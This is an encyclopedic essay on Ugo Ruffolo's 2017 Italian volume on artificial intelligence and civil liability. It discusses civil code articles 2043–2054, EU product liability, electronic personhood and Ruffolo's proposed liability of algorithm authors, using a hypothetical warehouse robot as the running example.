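# Ugo Ruffolo's edited volume "Intelligenza artificiale e responsabilità" (Giuffrè, 2017)

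## The book, its authors and the law it starts from

*Intelligenza artificiale e responsabilità* ("Artificial intelligence and liability") is a short collection of legal essays in Italian about who is liable when robots, self-driving cars and other learning machines cause harm. Ugo Ruffolo, a civil lawyer from Bologna, edited the book and wrote nearly half of it, and the Milan publisher Giuffrè published it in 2017. It is an early work on the subject, though Italian lawyers had already been writing about robots for some years.

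The problem comes from machines whose behaviour changes with training or experience. Ricciardelli (2020), in *Automazione self-learning e responsabilità civile*, compares a refrigerator, which starts cooling when its sensors detect too much warmth, with a driverless car instructed to get its owner home as fast as possible. The car may take different routes on different days, and the owner cannot predict which. With neural networks, even the programmer cannot fully reconstruct how the machine got from input to output. If the machine then hurts someone, the victim may be unable to prove what went wrong or who caused it. The feared result, which lawyers call a "responsibility gap", is that the loss stays with the victim or falls on someone who does not deserve it.

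### Six chapters and a conference

Ruffolo wrote the first three chapters, which run to about page 62 of some 135. The first is the theoretical core, and its title ends with the question "towards an 'algorithm liability'?" (*verso una "responsabilità da algoritmo"?*), meaning that whoever devised a machine's learning algorithm would be directly liable to victims. Under the first heading, he presents the chapter as a contribution to a "manifesto" of robot law. He then reviews the existing rules on harm caused by animals and by other people, asks how far they can be extended to machines, and ends with the idea of the robot as a legal person. His second chapter is about self-driving cars. The third, on medicine and pharmaceuticals, is only ten pages long. Although its title includes the word "liabilities", its three headings concern new medical uses of the technology, drugs, and the inviolability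 of the human body.

Andrea Amidei wrote the longest chapter, more than forty pages on European Union law. He concludes in favour of a "two-track" system (*doppio binario*), with general liability rules based on product liability principles and separate regulation for each sector. Maria Costanza writes about the contracts of businesses that run on robots, their liability to third parties and the claims they can then make against others. Francesco Di Giovanni closes by discussing contracts that intelligent machines conclude and whether anyone has really consented to an outcome that nobody could foresee.

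Giovanni Paciullo, who wrote the preface, was rector of the Università per Stranieri di Perugia, a state university for foreign students. On 29 November 2017 the university hosted a conference with the same title as the book. The programme, Università per Stranieri di Perugia's *Intelligenza artificiale e responsabilità* (2017), lists the authors' posts at the time. Ruffolo was a former full professor of civil law at Bologna, and Amidei was a lawyer with a Bologna doctorate. Costanza was a full professor of private law at Pavia, and Di Giovanni held the same rank and subject at Bari. All four gave talks whose titles match or nearly match those of their chapters.

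Four other speakers have no chapter. Antongiulio Lombardi, head of regulatory affairs at the telephone company Wind Tre, shared a slot with Carl Taylor of the Hutchison Whampoa group on artificial intelligence "governed via the web". Marilù Capparelli, general counsel of Google Italy, spoke on sectoral regulation, and Stefano Forges Davanzati, a partner and director of the firm GBSAPRI, spoke on driverless cars and the "revolution" in insurance. The book therefore contains only the lawyers' part of the day. Ruffolo's chapters cover some of the missing material, under headings on intelligence located remotely on a network and on the network operator's role in car accidents. No heading in the book covers insurance, which is a pity, since insurers pay for a good deal of accidental harm.

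### Who was liable for what in 2017

The authors start from two bodies of law. The older is the part of the Italian civil code of 1942 on tort liability, the duty to compensate someone for harm even without a contract between the parties. Under the general rule in article 2043, the victim has to prove that the other person acted intentionally or carelessly. The articles from 2047 onwards deal with particular kinds of defendant and lighten that burden to varying degrees.

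| Article | Who is liable | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| 2043 | Anyone who wrongfully harms another, intentionally or carelessly | No special defence; the victim must prove fault |
| 2047 | Whoever must supervise a person incapable of understanding or intention | Proof that they could not have prevented the act |
| 2048 | Parents and guardians, for minors who live with them; teachers of a trade or art, for pupils and apprentices under their supervision | Proof that they could not have prevented the act |
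| 2049 | Employers, for wrongful acts of their staff in the course of their tasks | None |
| 2050 | Whoever carries on a dangerous activity | Proof that they took all suitable measures to avoid the harm |
| 2051 | The custodian of a thing, meaning the person with effective control of it | Proof of a chance event |
| 2052 | The owner or user of an animal, even one that is lost or has escaped | Proof of a chance event |
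| 2053 | The owner of a building that collapses | Proof that neither poor maintenance nor faulty construction was the cause |
| 2054 | The driver of a vehicle, and the owner jointly | Driver: proof of having done everything possible to avoid the harm. Owner: proof that the vehicle was on the road against their will. Neither defence works for faults of construction or maintenance |

A chance event (*caso fortuito*) is, roughly, something outside the custodian's control that nobody could have foreseen or prevented.

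A self-learning machine is clearly a thing, but it also behaves a little like an animal, may do an employee's work and, while someone is training it, is somewhat like a pupil. Several rows of the table therefore seem to fit. The choice between them affects who can avoid liability, because an employer has no defence under article 2049, while the operator of a dangerous activity can avoid liability by showing adequate precautions.

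In the fourth heading of his first chapter, Ruffolo proposes reading articles 2049 to 2054 (with only part of the last) as one system of liability without fault. On this reading, a person is liable for a thing, an animal or another human being because that person benefits from it or uses it as a tool. He had already argued for a unified reading in a 1976 book on vicarious liability. The wording of the code does not require this interpretation. In *Artificial Intelligence e responsabilità* (2022), a long essay restating his position, Ruffolo himself describes how Italian lawyers clung to the idea that such rules merely presume fault, and took "chance event" to mean absence of fault.

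Product liability is the newer body of law. In 2017 it consisted of Directive 85/374/EEC and articles 114 to 127 of the Italian Consumer Code, which implement the directive. The producer is liable for harm that a defect causes, and a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people may legitimately expect. The victim must prove the harm, the defect and the causal link between them, but not fault.

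The limits on producers' liability cause problems when the product is a learning machine. A producer can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went into circulation, which makes it harder for the victim to get compensation if the machine learned the harmful behaviour later. A producer can also plead development risk by arguing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. Damage to property counts only if the property is of a kind that people normally use privately, so if a defective robot wrecks a factory's equipment, the owner has to claim under the civil code instead.

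Five days before the Perugia conference, Ugo Pagallo, who had published a book on the law of robots in 2013, wrote that the European Commission had been consulting on changes to the directive since September 2016. Albertini (2017) reproduces his message in the mailing-list exchange *diritti e responsabilita' AI*. The revision ended in 2024 with Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which replaces the old text for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

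### Parliament's "gaps" and Ruffolo's reply

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution with recommendations to the Commission on civil law rules for robotics. The resolution was not binding, because only the Commission can formally propose such legislation, but it shaped the debate. Parliament reasoned that once robots make their own decisions, the traditional rules may fail to identify the person who caused the harm and should compensate for it. It also considered the product liability directive insufficient for machines whose learning makes them somewhat unpredictable.

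Parliament asked the Commission to choose between strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, and a "risk management" approach focused on whoever was best placed to limit the danger. It also asked the Commission to consider compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, a legal status that would make the most sophisticated robots themselves owe compensation. According to Studio Legale Finocchiaro's *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 slide deck, the Commission replied favourably on 16 May 2017 and undertook to assess the proposals. The slides also list the inadequacy of a model based on intent and fault among the problems to solve, so the concern was shared outside the EU institutions.

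In the heading on page 13 of the 2017 book, Ruffolo writes of the "alleged" regulatory gaps (*pretesi "vuoti normativi"*) in the resolution and says that interpretation can "very often" produce results that are satisfactory and also strongly innovative. Amidei seems to have thought similarly, since one of his headings calls some of the issues before the EU legislator "false problems". Ruffolo's "very often" leaves room for cases that existing law does not cover, and the chapter title, with its question mark, suggests that he was himself looking for something new.

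Ruffolo gives his reasons most fully in the 2022 essay. He argues that continental codes are meant to be complete. A judge who finds no rule directly on point can read an existing one more broadly, apply it by analogy or turn to general principles, and an apparent gap is sometimes just a legislature's decision not to regulate. Needless new rules also have unplanned effects on the rest of the legal system. He would therefore keep legislation mainly for technical standards in each sector and leave compensation to the general law, perhaps with some clarification of product liability. He adds that old and new machines will operate side by side during a long transition, such as autonomous cars among human drivers, and that the old law will inevitably govern both. He concludes from this that the main novelties will come from reinterpreting the rules in force, and cites his 2017 chapter for the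 point.

He supports all this with history, claiming that over the last two centuries the law adapted "almost always" by interpretation. The argument is weaker than it looks, because the claim fits France better than Italy. The French civil code of 1804 mentioned liability for things in one's keeping only in passing, and over more than a century French courts used those few words to build a law of accidents that came to include cars. In Italy, as Ruffolo himself recounts, the drafters of the 1942 code wrote new articles, 2050 for dangerous activities and 2054 for vehicles. So two of the rules he relies on most for intelligent machines came from new legislation.

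Other Italian authors have reached conclusions similar to his. Corselli (2022), in *Tecnologie robotiche e responsabilità extracontrattuale*, compared continental and common law systems, reviewed the American cases on harm by robots, and found the existing tools sufficient, at least for now. Ricciardelli doubts that a country with so many parallel grounds of liability could offer no protection at all, though he also notes that Italian scholars who tested those grounds one by one reached conflicting results. That disagreement seems to me to matter more to a victim deciding whether to sue, because a rule that might apply, on a reading some scholars defend, is less useful than one that does apply.

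### Forerunners, successors and citations

The idea of trying existing rules first was not new in Italy. In 2012, in a first survey of robots and law, Santosuosso, Boscarato and Caroleo recommended considering new rules only if the existing ones offered no adequate solution. Imbruglia (2020), in *L'intelligenza artificiale (IA) e le regole. Appunti*, quotes them and treats the point as practically undisputed among scholars. In 2013 Bertolini argued, in English, for analysing robots as products. In 2016 Gaeta wrote on automation and liability for car accidents, Palmerini on robotics and law following a European research project, and Taddei Elmi and Romano on robots under current and possible future law. The 2017 book's original contribution, if it made one, is more likely its thesis on algorithm liability, which Ruffolo dates to his opening chapter.

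Members of the group published again in July 2019, when the law journal *Giurisprudenza italiana* carried Ruffolo's article on machine learning and algorithm liability, pieces by Costanza and Amidei, and an article on autonomous vehicles by Ruffolo and Enrico Al Mureden. A much larger volume, *Intelligenza artificiale - Il diritto, i diritti, l'etica*, followed in 2020. The publisher's description, Lefebvre Giuffrè's *Intelligenza artificiale*, repeats the "manifesto" phrase of 2017 almost word for word and gives the choice between new rules and new interpretations as the central theme. The volume had more contributors than the 2017 book, and the cover text of Ruffolo's *Intelligenza artificiale* lists among them fifteen full professors, the presidents of the Council of State and of the Milan court, and Google's legal director for Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

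In the same year Uricchio, Riccio and Ruffolo published *Intelligenza Artificiale tra etica e diritti*, a collection of responses to the European Union's white paper on the subject. A volume of twenty-six lectures came out in 2021 and a joint work by Ruffolo and Amidei in 2024. The medical chapter in the 2017 volume is brief, but Ruffolo also wrote the opening part of a book on artificial intelligence in medical devices, with sections on diagnostics, surgery, telemedicine and certification.

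It is hard to establish how much of this others trace to the 2017 book. Ruffolo is the one person who demonstrably cites it for its theses. In the 2022 essay he cites the opening chapter on the priority of interpretation, the use of article 2050 and algorithm liability, and the second chapter on cars. He also points out that an expert group of the Italian economic development ministry concluded in July 2019 that new laws were unnecessary and that article 2050 could apply, in line with what he had written "years ago". He does not show that the group got the idea from him.

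Others cite the later texts. Imbruglia cites the 2019 article for the moderate view that studying a technology's legal effects may lead lawyers to extend some rules and rethink others. De Mari Casareto dal Verme's 2024 monograph on the grounds of liability, *Intelligenza artificiale e responsabilità civile*, cites the 2021 lectures, but for a chapter by Maurizio Gabbrielli on logic and deep learning. Searches found no review of the 2017 book.

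In his introduction to the 2021 lectures, Mezzetti credits Ruffolo with contributions of decisive importance to the founding of artificial intelligence law. Mezzetti is a professor of constitutional law at Bologna, Ruffolo's old university, and was introducing a volume that Ruffolo had edited. He praises Ruffolo's work in general and does not mention the 2017 collection. On this evidence, the book mattered mostly as a first draft of ideas that reached other scholars through the 2019 article and the volumes after it.

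## Liability of owners, users and businesses, and the idea of the robot as a legal person

### Slaves, oxen and machines

People who call for new robot laws usually start from the fact that autonomous machines do things their owners did not choose and could not foresee. Ruffolo answers that owners have been in this position since antiquity. His 2022 essay begins with Roman slavery, in which the law treated human beings, the most capable learners there are, as property and tools. Roman jurists argued for centuries about when a master had to pay for harm a slave had done, whether a slave could hold assets of his own, and which flaws of character counted as defects in a sale. In farming societies, the typical working equipment was an animal, and similar questions arose about its temper and the harm it did.

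The French courts built their law of accidents on a passing phrase about things. According to Ruffolo, they did this by extending the code's much fuller article on animals. The Italian drafters of 1942 worded the two rules alike, in article 2052 for animals and article 2051 for things. Ruffolo concludes that a formula first written for animals, as intelligent property, suits things even better now that some of them have a kind of intelligence.

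The outline of this argument dates from 2017, but no heading in Ruffolo's opening chapter mentions slaves, so only the later text is known to include the Roman history.

### One principle for six articles

The unified reading of articles 2049 to 2054, which Ruffolo called a "hypothesis" (*ipotesi*) in 2017, draws a principle from this history. It grew out of the 1976 book *La responsabilità vicaria*, which is about the duty to pay for harm done by someone else. An employer pays for an employee's wrongful act even after choosing and supervising the employee with care, and a natural explanation is that the work serves the employer's ends. If that is the reason, it applies equally to someone who keeps a guard dog or runs a boiler. Liability is then no longer based on fault, and the next heading in the 2017 chapter ends "beyond the primacy of fault". A judge who accepts the principle has a reason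 to read doubtful defences narrowly, so that even a careful owner pays.

The articles do not line up quite so neatly. Article 2050, on dangerous activities, excuses an operator who took all suitable measures, which looks like a test of care. Ruffolo keeps it in the system but leaves out the driver's liability under article 2054, where the defence is rather similar. (In a heading of his second chapter the driver's paragraph is back, perhaps by a slip.)

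Benefit is also an unreliable way to decide who should be liable. De Mari Casareto dal Verme recalls that some writers once defined the custodian of a thing as whoever profits from it. Critics objected that several people may profit from the same thing, while the employee who operates it may gain nothing. The other half of Ruffolo's formula, use as a tool of one's own activity, fits the employee's case better, because the activity is the employer's. The civil lawyer Cesare Salvi prefers a smaller group of rules, covering things, animals, buildings and defective vehicles but not employers.

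### Five rules and a warehouse robot

Suppose a logistics company uses a robot to carry crates from the shelves to the loading bay. The robot improves its routes with experience. It learns to save a few seconds by cutting behind the parked lorries, where visiting drivers stand, and hits a driver who has no contract with the company.

Article 2051 is the easiest rule to apply. The company is the robot's custodian because it decides where the robot works and who may go near it. The driver has to prove that the robot injured him, but not that anyone was at fault or that the robot was defective. Italian courts also require the victim to prove that the thing was dangerous if it is inert, like a pavement, but not if it has an internal force. De Mari Casareto dal Verme cites a 2022 judgment in which the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court, held a supermarket operator liable after automatic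 doors closed on a customer.

The distinction can produce odd results. In 2020 a Milan court classed a motorway toll barrier as inert although it had just come down in front of a motorcyclist, reasoning that the rider's own movement contributed to the accident. A court might likewise class a program with no body as inert, which would make the victim's task harder. De Mari Casareto dal Verme disagrees with this approach, arguing that a decision an algorithm makes without human help is itself a kind of internal force.

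Applying article 2052 to robots would treat them like dogs or other animals. Ruffolo lists a 2020 chapter by Costanza among the works in favour of applying the article, at least by analogy, so two of the 2017 book's four contributors later disagreed on the point. Other supporters have compared an animal with the Roomba, a robotic vacuum cleaner that finds its way round the furniture and returns to its socket to recharge. The Italian ministry's 2019 expert group found the idea attractive for a more practical reason. Procida Mirabelli di Lauro (2020) reports in *Le intelligenze artificiali tra responsabilità civile e sicurezza sociale* that the group noted that article 2052 makes either the owner or the current user liable, so the owner of a rented robot would not pay for harm that occurred while a customer was using it.

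Ruffolo replies that an animal has a limited but general intelligence, since it knows that fire burns and that heavy objects fall, whereas artificial intelligence is narrow. He adds that the code already has one rule for living creatures and another for things, and a robot is a thing. The first argument is weaker now that general-purpose models exist, but the second does not depend on the state of the technology. The choice between articles 2051 and 2052 matters more in theory than in practice for the injured driver, because both allow the same defence and the custodian of a rented robot would normally be the customer anyway.

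Article 2049 matters more, because under it an employer cannot avoid liability by proving care. If a human forklift driver had taken the same shortcut, the company would have had to pay, and it seems strange that automating the job should give the company a defence. The German legal theorist Gunther Teubner accordingly treats autonomous software agents as "digital employees", and would make the business that uses them liable without fault for their wrongful decisions. To do this, he recognises the software as a partial legal subject, able to act on someone else's behalf.

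Ruffolo objects that article 2049 presupposes a wrongful act by the employee and ties this wrongfulness to human free will. A machine cannot intend harm or be careless in the human sense. De Mari Casareto dal Verme agrees, but he also cites a judgment that makes the employer liable even if nobody can identify the employee responsible, in which case a court can hardly have examined that employee's state of mind. Ruffolo himself mentions decisions that extend the article to helpers that are companies, so the human element may matter less than he suggests.

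Procida Mirabelli di Lauro has a better answer. He sees Teubner's theory as a way to fill gaps in German law, which lets an employer avoid tort liability by proving care in choosing the employee and has no equivalent of article 2051. Italian lawyers do not need the theory for that. The theory would also leave the injured driver worse off, because he would have to prove that the algorithm behaved wrongfully, while under article 2051 he only has to prove that the robot hit him.

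That leaves the rules on supervisors (article 2047) and on parents and teachers (article 2048). Some authors have proposed article 2048, with the company as a sort of parent, because a robot that learns from the people around it resembles a child or an apprentice. But article 2048 applies to minors who are capable of understanding and intention, and article 2047 to people who are not, so a judge would first have to decide whether the robot had that capacity. Ruffolo considers both rules too specific to human beings to be applied to robots by analogy. De Mari Casareto dal Verme adds that a parent's liability comes from a legal duty to bring up the child, and that the maker's initial design generally shapes a machine more than its later teachers do. The analogy would not help the victim much either, since a parent or supervisor can escape liability by proving that they could not have prevented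 the act.

In 2022 Ruffolo relied on article 2051 for those who keep or train a machine, with articles 2043 and 2050 in support, and rejected the other four. De Mari Casareto dal Verme cites his 2019 article for the same rejections, so he had reached this position by that year. It is uncertain whether he already held it in 2017. The headings of his opening chapter feature articles 2049 and 2052 prominently, but as parts of the unified system, and they don't show whether the two articles apply directly to machines.

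His conclusion is somewhat at odds with his historical argument that the law can cope with intelligent machines because it has long coped with intelligent slaves and animals. Of the five rules he tested, he kept the rule on things, which applies equally to a boiler. The history still helps him to explain why that rule is strict, but it is no longer clear that his argument depends on the machine's intelligence.

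### Chance events, remote machines and outside trainers

The company's remaining defence under article 2051 is to argue that there was a chance event, because nobody could have foreseen the shortcut. Ruffolo touches on this only in passing. He writes that classifying some uses of artificial intelligence as dangerous activities would help clarify how chance events relate to "deviant" self-learning, but he does not say how they relate.

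The case law that Procida Mirabelli di Lauro collects is unfavourable to the company. A chance event must be unforeseeable and come from outside the thing, and if the cause remains unknown, the custodian is liable. In a French case of 1896, on which much of this law rests, a tugboat's boiler exploded and the owner could not escape liability by proving that the builder was at fault or that the defect was hidden. A learned shortcut seems closer to a hidden defect than to an earthquake, because it arises inside the robot. By this logic it is not a chance event, however surprising it may be.

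The company could still blame an outsider, such as a hacker who had altered the robot's routes. That defence might succeed if the company could neither foresee nor prevent the attack. Blaming the driver for standing in the wrong place would be harder. In 2017 the Court of Cassation overturned a Milan judgment that had accepted a victim's negligence as enough, and required that the custodian also be unable to foresee it. People often walk around loading bays, so the company could probably have foreseen where the driver stood.

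The custodian's liability is harder to apply if the robot's software runs on the supplier's servers and the supplier trained it on data from other warehouses. Ruffolo saw this difficulty in 2017, when he put remotely located intelligence and the custodian's liability under the same heading. In 2022 he added the trainer, who appears in none of the 2017 headings. By trainer he means anyone who instructs the machine or exposes it to experiences that shape its conduct. The trainer would be liable at least alongside others, mainly under article 2051.

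French lawyers can deal with such cases by distinguishing custody of a thing's structure from custody of its behaviour. One person is liable for internal defects and another for how the thing moves and how people use it. Ruffolo recalls that some French writers gave custody of the structure to the manufacturer, even after it had parted with the object. The line is hard to draw for a learning machine, because the shortcut is behaviour that has become part of the structure.

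De Mari Casareto dal Verme suggests that a producer who keeps updating the software might remain a custodian. But he also defines a custodian as someone with exclusive power over the use and upkeep of the thing, which is hard to reconcile with having two custodians at once. The same definition answers a different objection, that nobody can be the custodian of a machine whose decisions nobody controls. He argues that custody depends on power over the thing, and the company has that power even if it cannot control each decision, because it can switch the robot off.

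### Businesses that use robots, and contracts made by machines

Costanza's chapter in Ruffolo's 2017 volume, about a dozen pages long, considers such accidents from the company's side. She first asks whether a robot is a legal subject or merely something capable of acting. She discusses the producer's position only after the business's own liability and just before the business's claims against others, which suggests that she thinks the business pays first and then pursues the producer. The headings don't show which legal provision she based the business's liability on, and Ruffolo and De Mari Casareto dal Verme cite her later articles instead of this chapter.

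Article 2055 sets out the general law on such claims. As Procida Mirabelli di Lauro explains, everyone liable for the same harm owes the victim the whole sum, even if one is liable for carelessness and another without fault. Whoever pays can recover a share from the others according to the seriousness of each one's fault and its consequences, and for defective products also according to the risk attributable to each. If there is doubt about the shares, they are equal. So if the logistics company pays the driver €200,000 and can show that the producer is also liable, it might recover half because no expert can tell whether the factory's design or the warehouse's training produced the shortcut.

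If the robot crushes a customer's stored goods, the customer would sue in contract instead. Article 1228 makes a contracting party liable for the intentional or negligent acts of the helpers it uses to perform the contract. Treating a robot as such a helper raises the same difficulty as under article 2049.

Di Giovanni's chapter concerns machines that make contracts themselves. If the warehouse's purchasing software orders forty thousand pallets at a price no manager would have accepted, the traditional answer is that the company has bought them. Germany's Federal Court of Justice, in a decision that Procida Mirabelli di Lauro cites, held that the person or business using a computer system, not the system itself, makes the declaration. In 2002 the Italian jurist Giusella Finocchiaro had already called contracts made through software agents a "false legal problem" in the title of an article.

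This establishes whose consent it is, but the consent may still not have been real. In the 2017 table of contents, Di Giovanni refers to the machine's "alleged" legal personality (*pretesa soggettività*), which suggests he did not want to make the software a party to the contract. He then gives separate headings to the unforeseeability of the results and to ways of checking that consent is effective, so he probably did not think the traditional answer resolved every problem.

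His reasons are clearer in a 2019 article that Procida Mirabelli di Lauro quotes. Software can now handle every stage of a contract, from finding the other party to carrying out the bargain. In high-frequency trading, the algorithm determines whether, when and on what terms to contract. Di Giovanni calls this autonomy, as opposed to mere automation. Nobody at the warehouse set the price of the pallets the way someone sets a vending machine's prices.

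### Electronic personality

If it is so hard to say which human should pay, one might make the robot pay. The European Parliament's 2017 resolution suggested this as a long-term idea and called such robots "electronic persons". The money could come from a fund to which people would contribute when a robot went on the market, and a public register would link each robot to its fund. Another option in the resolution would have limited the liability of producers, owners and users who paid into a fund or took out insurance.

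The best case for making the robot a legal person starts with victims who cannot find out whether the programmer, the trainer or the owner caused the harm. They would at least have one identifiable defendant with money set aside. Supporters add that it is unfair to blame any human for a decision that no human could predict. The legal technique would not be new either, since companies own property and pay damages without being human. Ruffolo cites an older precedent, the *peculium*, a separate fund that a Roman slave could use to run a business.

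His main objection concerns the size of the fund. Suppose the warehouse robot has a fund of €50,000 and the driver's injuries are worth €400,000. If only the robot is liable, the driver loses €350,000, and legal personality protects the company and the producer, who could have paid. This objection is decisive against any scheme in which the robot's liability replaces everyone else's. It is much weaker if the robot is liable in addition to the others, and Ruffolo accepts that the robot's direct liability would not automatically exclude theirs.

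In that case, however, it is hard to see what legal personality adds, because one can set money aside for victims without creating a new kind of person. De Mari Casareto dal Verme cites Amidei's 2017 chapter for this point, so Ruffolo is not quite the only author to cite the book for an argument. De Mari Casareto dal Verme also rejects the comparison with companies, because human beings make a company's decisions, and warns that people could use robot persons to hide assets from creditors, launder money or avoid tax.

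Ruffolo also raises a problem about fault. Under article 2043, a human being is liable only for intentional or careless harm. Robots have no obvious equivalent of intent or carelessness, so a court would have to invent one or hold them liable without fault. The law might then treat two people with identical injuries differently because a human hit one and a robot hit the other. The code already allows some differences of this kind, for example between drivers and pedestrians, so this point is weaker than the one about money.

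In the 2022 essay, Ruffolo calls it naive to create a legal person merely to have someone to sue, but he does not reject electronic personality for every purpose. He thinks a machine with general intelligence would have a moral claim to some form of legal recognition, and that the real debate concerns its rights. It is unclear from the heading on "personification" in his 2017 chapter which side he took then.

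Parliament changed its mind fairly quickly. A group of experts had opposed the proposal in an open letter to the Commission, arguing that the law could always attribute liability to an existing natural or legal person. In October 2020 Parliament adopted a new resolution on civil liability for artificial intelligence. According to Ruffolo, Parliament declared that liability rules that worked well did not need a complete revision, asked for specific adjustments so that victims would not go uncompensated, and expressly said there was no need to give artificial intelligence systems legal personality.

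## Liability of producers and of the algorithm's author

The experts who opposed electronic personality argued that the law could always find an existing person to pay. In the warehouse, that person is usually the company that keeps the robot. But the company did not design the robot to learn, and it may be bankrupt or have a defence. The injured driver will then look for a defendant further up the supply chain. Ruffolo's most distinctive proposal would make the algorithm's author liable too, who would otherwise owe the driver nothing.

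### From algorithm to component

Suppose three firms made the robot. A small laboratory devised the learning algorithm, a software house wrote it into a control program, and a manufacturer put the program into a machine. The driver can sue the manufacturer under the product liability rules. The laboratory would normally be liable only to the software house, under their contract.

In the seventh heading of his 2017 opening chapter, Ruffolo asks whether the law is moving towards liability for devising something (*responsabilità "da ideazione"*), or even algorithm liability. He begins his full argument, in the 2022 essay, by saying that an ordinary design determines what a product is when it leaves the factory, but a learning algorithm also affects how the product changes afterwards, including for the worse. The algorithm is therefore one of the causes of the machine's later behaviour.

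From this he concludes that the algorithm is a component of the robot, distinct even from the software that contains it. The law treats the maker of a component as a producer, so the laboratory would owe the driver compensation if its component was defective. In his view, a learning algorithm is defective if it lacks built-in limits (*"blocchi"*) to stop the machine from learning harmful conduct. He speaks of an "ethical" machine and mentions Asimov's laws of robotics, but he asks only for limits that keep the machine within the law. This requirement covers algorithmic discrimination but not moral dilemmas.

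### Is an algorithm a product?

The 1985 directive covers movable things and expressly adds electricity. Ruffolo relies on Italian writers who treat software like electricity. The comparison can also count against him, because the drafters thought they had to name electricity and did not name software. Still, a faulty control program can injure someone just as faulty brakes can, and it would be odd if its maker escaped liability because the customer downloaded it.

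Liability for an algorithm alone is harder to justify. Ruffolo describes an algorithm as the mere description of a procedure, or a simple mathematical formula. If devising one is enough to create liability, a mathematician who publishes a training method in a journal might owe compensation to people injured by robots she did not know existed. In 2021 the EU Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. It held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Ruffolo cites the judgment on another point, but it is unhelpful to him here because a published formula looks rather like the advice.

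The thesis is more plausible if it covers only people who supply an algorithm for use in a product, and Ruffolo's expression "author-supplier" suggests this narrower reading. The laboratory then resembles a firm that supplies brakes. But this version is less original, since it is close to the claim that software suppliers make components.

Causation is a further difficulty. Procida Mirabelli di Lauro stresses that learning algorithms feed on data, and quotes Ruffolo's 2019 remark that bad training can corrupt a machine that was "born good". If the same algorithm runs safely in a thousand warehouses and causes an accident in one, the data or the training is the more likely cause. The laboratory's liability then depends on whether it should have built in limits that would have withstood bad training.

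Ruffolo counts Procida Mirabelli di Lauro among the scholars who accepted algorithm liability. Procida Mirabelli di Lauro, however, treats everyone in the production chain as jointly liable, starting with the manufacturer of the machine, who can then recover a share from the algorithm's author. A direct claim against the laboratory therefore helps the driver mainly when the manufacturer is insolvent or out of reach.

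### Missing limits and the burden of proof

A product is legally defective if it is less safe than people may legitimately expect, so it need not be perfectly safe. A designer could easily have thought of giving the warehouse robot a fixed no-go area behind parked lorries, and the lack of one looks like a defect. A general limit against every unlawful act is much harder to build, partly because lawyers disagree about what is unlawful. Ruffolo's idea works well for dangers that a designer could have listed in advance, but less well for the surprising behaviour that prompted the debate.

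Procida Mirabelli di Lauro goes further and regards missing or malfunctioning safety limits as a defect, even if a hacker caused the malfunction. He also treats harmful anomalous behaviour as enough to show that the limits were missing or failed, which makes almost every such accident proof of a defect. He argues that victims would otherwise face an impossible task, because even the people who designed and trained a deep learning system may be unable to explain what it did. He agrees with a 2019 article by Amidei that the law cannot require a victim to prove something the designer may not know.

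In a line of cases on hair dye, an oven and a container of bleach, Italy's Court of Cassation required the victim to prove the defect separately, beyond showing that the product had caused harm. In October 2007 it took a view more favourable to victims. The victim had only to show that normal use had led to abnormal results, and the producer then had to prove that the defect did not exist when the product went into circulation.

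Procida Mirabelli di Lauro finds support for the generous view in a vaccine case the EU Court decided in 2017. A Frenchman had developed symptoms of multiple sclerosis within a month of his third dose of a hepatitis B vaccine. Medical research had neither established nor excluded a connection. The Court held that a judge could nevertheless infer both a defect and a causal link from serious, specific and consistent evidence, such as the timing, the absence of a family history and a significant number of similar reports. By the same reasoning, the driver could rely on the robot's abnormal behaviour without identifying the faulty line of code. But the Court also said that the burden of proof remained with the victim. The judgment allows judges to draw such inferences in the driver's favour but does not require them to.

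### Amidei's two tracks

Amidei's chapter in Ruffolo's 2017 volume discusses liability for robots at the European level. EU legislation on robots had mostly proceeded sector by sector, and Amidei saw the European Parliament's 2017 resolution as a first step towards a comprehensive approach. He proposed a "double track" that combined one common basis for compensation, drawn from the principles of product liability, with technical regulation by sector to address the great variety of robots.

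The 2019 article, which Procida Mirabelli di Lauro quotes at length, helps to explain why technical standards cannot replace liability for defects. Products are tested against a standard in advance, while a judge deciding whether a product was defective looks at how it behaved. A certificate may show that the warehouse robot brakes within two metres, but not what routes it will later learn. A product that breaches the standard is therefore defective, but compliance does not rule out a defect. Enrico Al Mureden, Ruffolo's co-author on cars, disagrees on the last point, citing American law, under which compliance with federal standards can protect the manufacturer.

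De Mari Casareto dal Verme likewise separates preventive duties from compensation, because no regulator can foresee every kind of harm. The weak part of Amidei's plan is its common basis. In 2019 he noted that the 1985 directive was written for "inert" goods, whereas intelligent products that start out identical become different with use. The directive's principles would have needed considerable revision before they could support the whole system.

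### Production as a dangerous activity

The biggest obstacle to a product liability claim is the development risk defence for undiscoverable defects. Procida Mirabelli di Lauro fears that for learning machines the defence would amount to general immunity. Ruffolo would avoid the defence by applying article 2050 of the civil code, on dangerous activities.

Ruffolo argues that producers can be liable because of a risk they would otherwise cite as an excuse, that of defects nobody can yet identify. Suppose that robots stay in use for ten years while safety technology improves every year. Their manufacturer can't identify the defects in advance, but it knows that some of the robots will probably turn out to have them. Ruffolo concludes that this high, well-known risk makes production itself dangerous. The 2017 chapter already used article 2050, but for this argument he refers only to his writings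 of 2019 and 2020.

Article 2050 helps victims less than it appears to. Ruffolo accepts that a judge must assess the producer's precautions by the knowledge available when the product was made and sold, so a producer who took every precaution then known would escape liability under this article as well. The advantage for victims lies in the burden of proof, and in Ruffolo's further claim that a producer who omitted suitable measures must pay even for unforeseeable harm that those measures would not have prevented. This is severe, because the omission did not cause the harm. Courts may be stricter still in practice. Procida Mirabelli di Lauro cites writers who observe that judges often treat the accident itself as proof that the precautions were inadequate.

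Italian courts have long applied article 2050 to producers when a danger in the manufacturing process carries over into the product, as with gas cylinders, fireworks and tobacco. Data protection is a closer precedent, because Italian legislation applied article 2050 to the processing of personal data until a 2018 reform. The legislature had therefore already extended the rule beyond physical dangers.

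The economic development ministry's expert group supported this approach in 2019. It saw no reason why the category of dangerous activities should exclude robots and other AI systems that interact with people. But it proposed compulsory insurance, as for cars, and a national guarantee fund for uninsured harm. Parliament would have to legislate for both, so the group trusted existing law mainly to determine who is liable, and less to ensure that victims are compensated.

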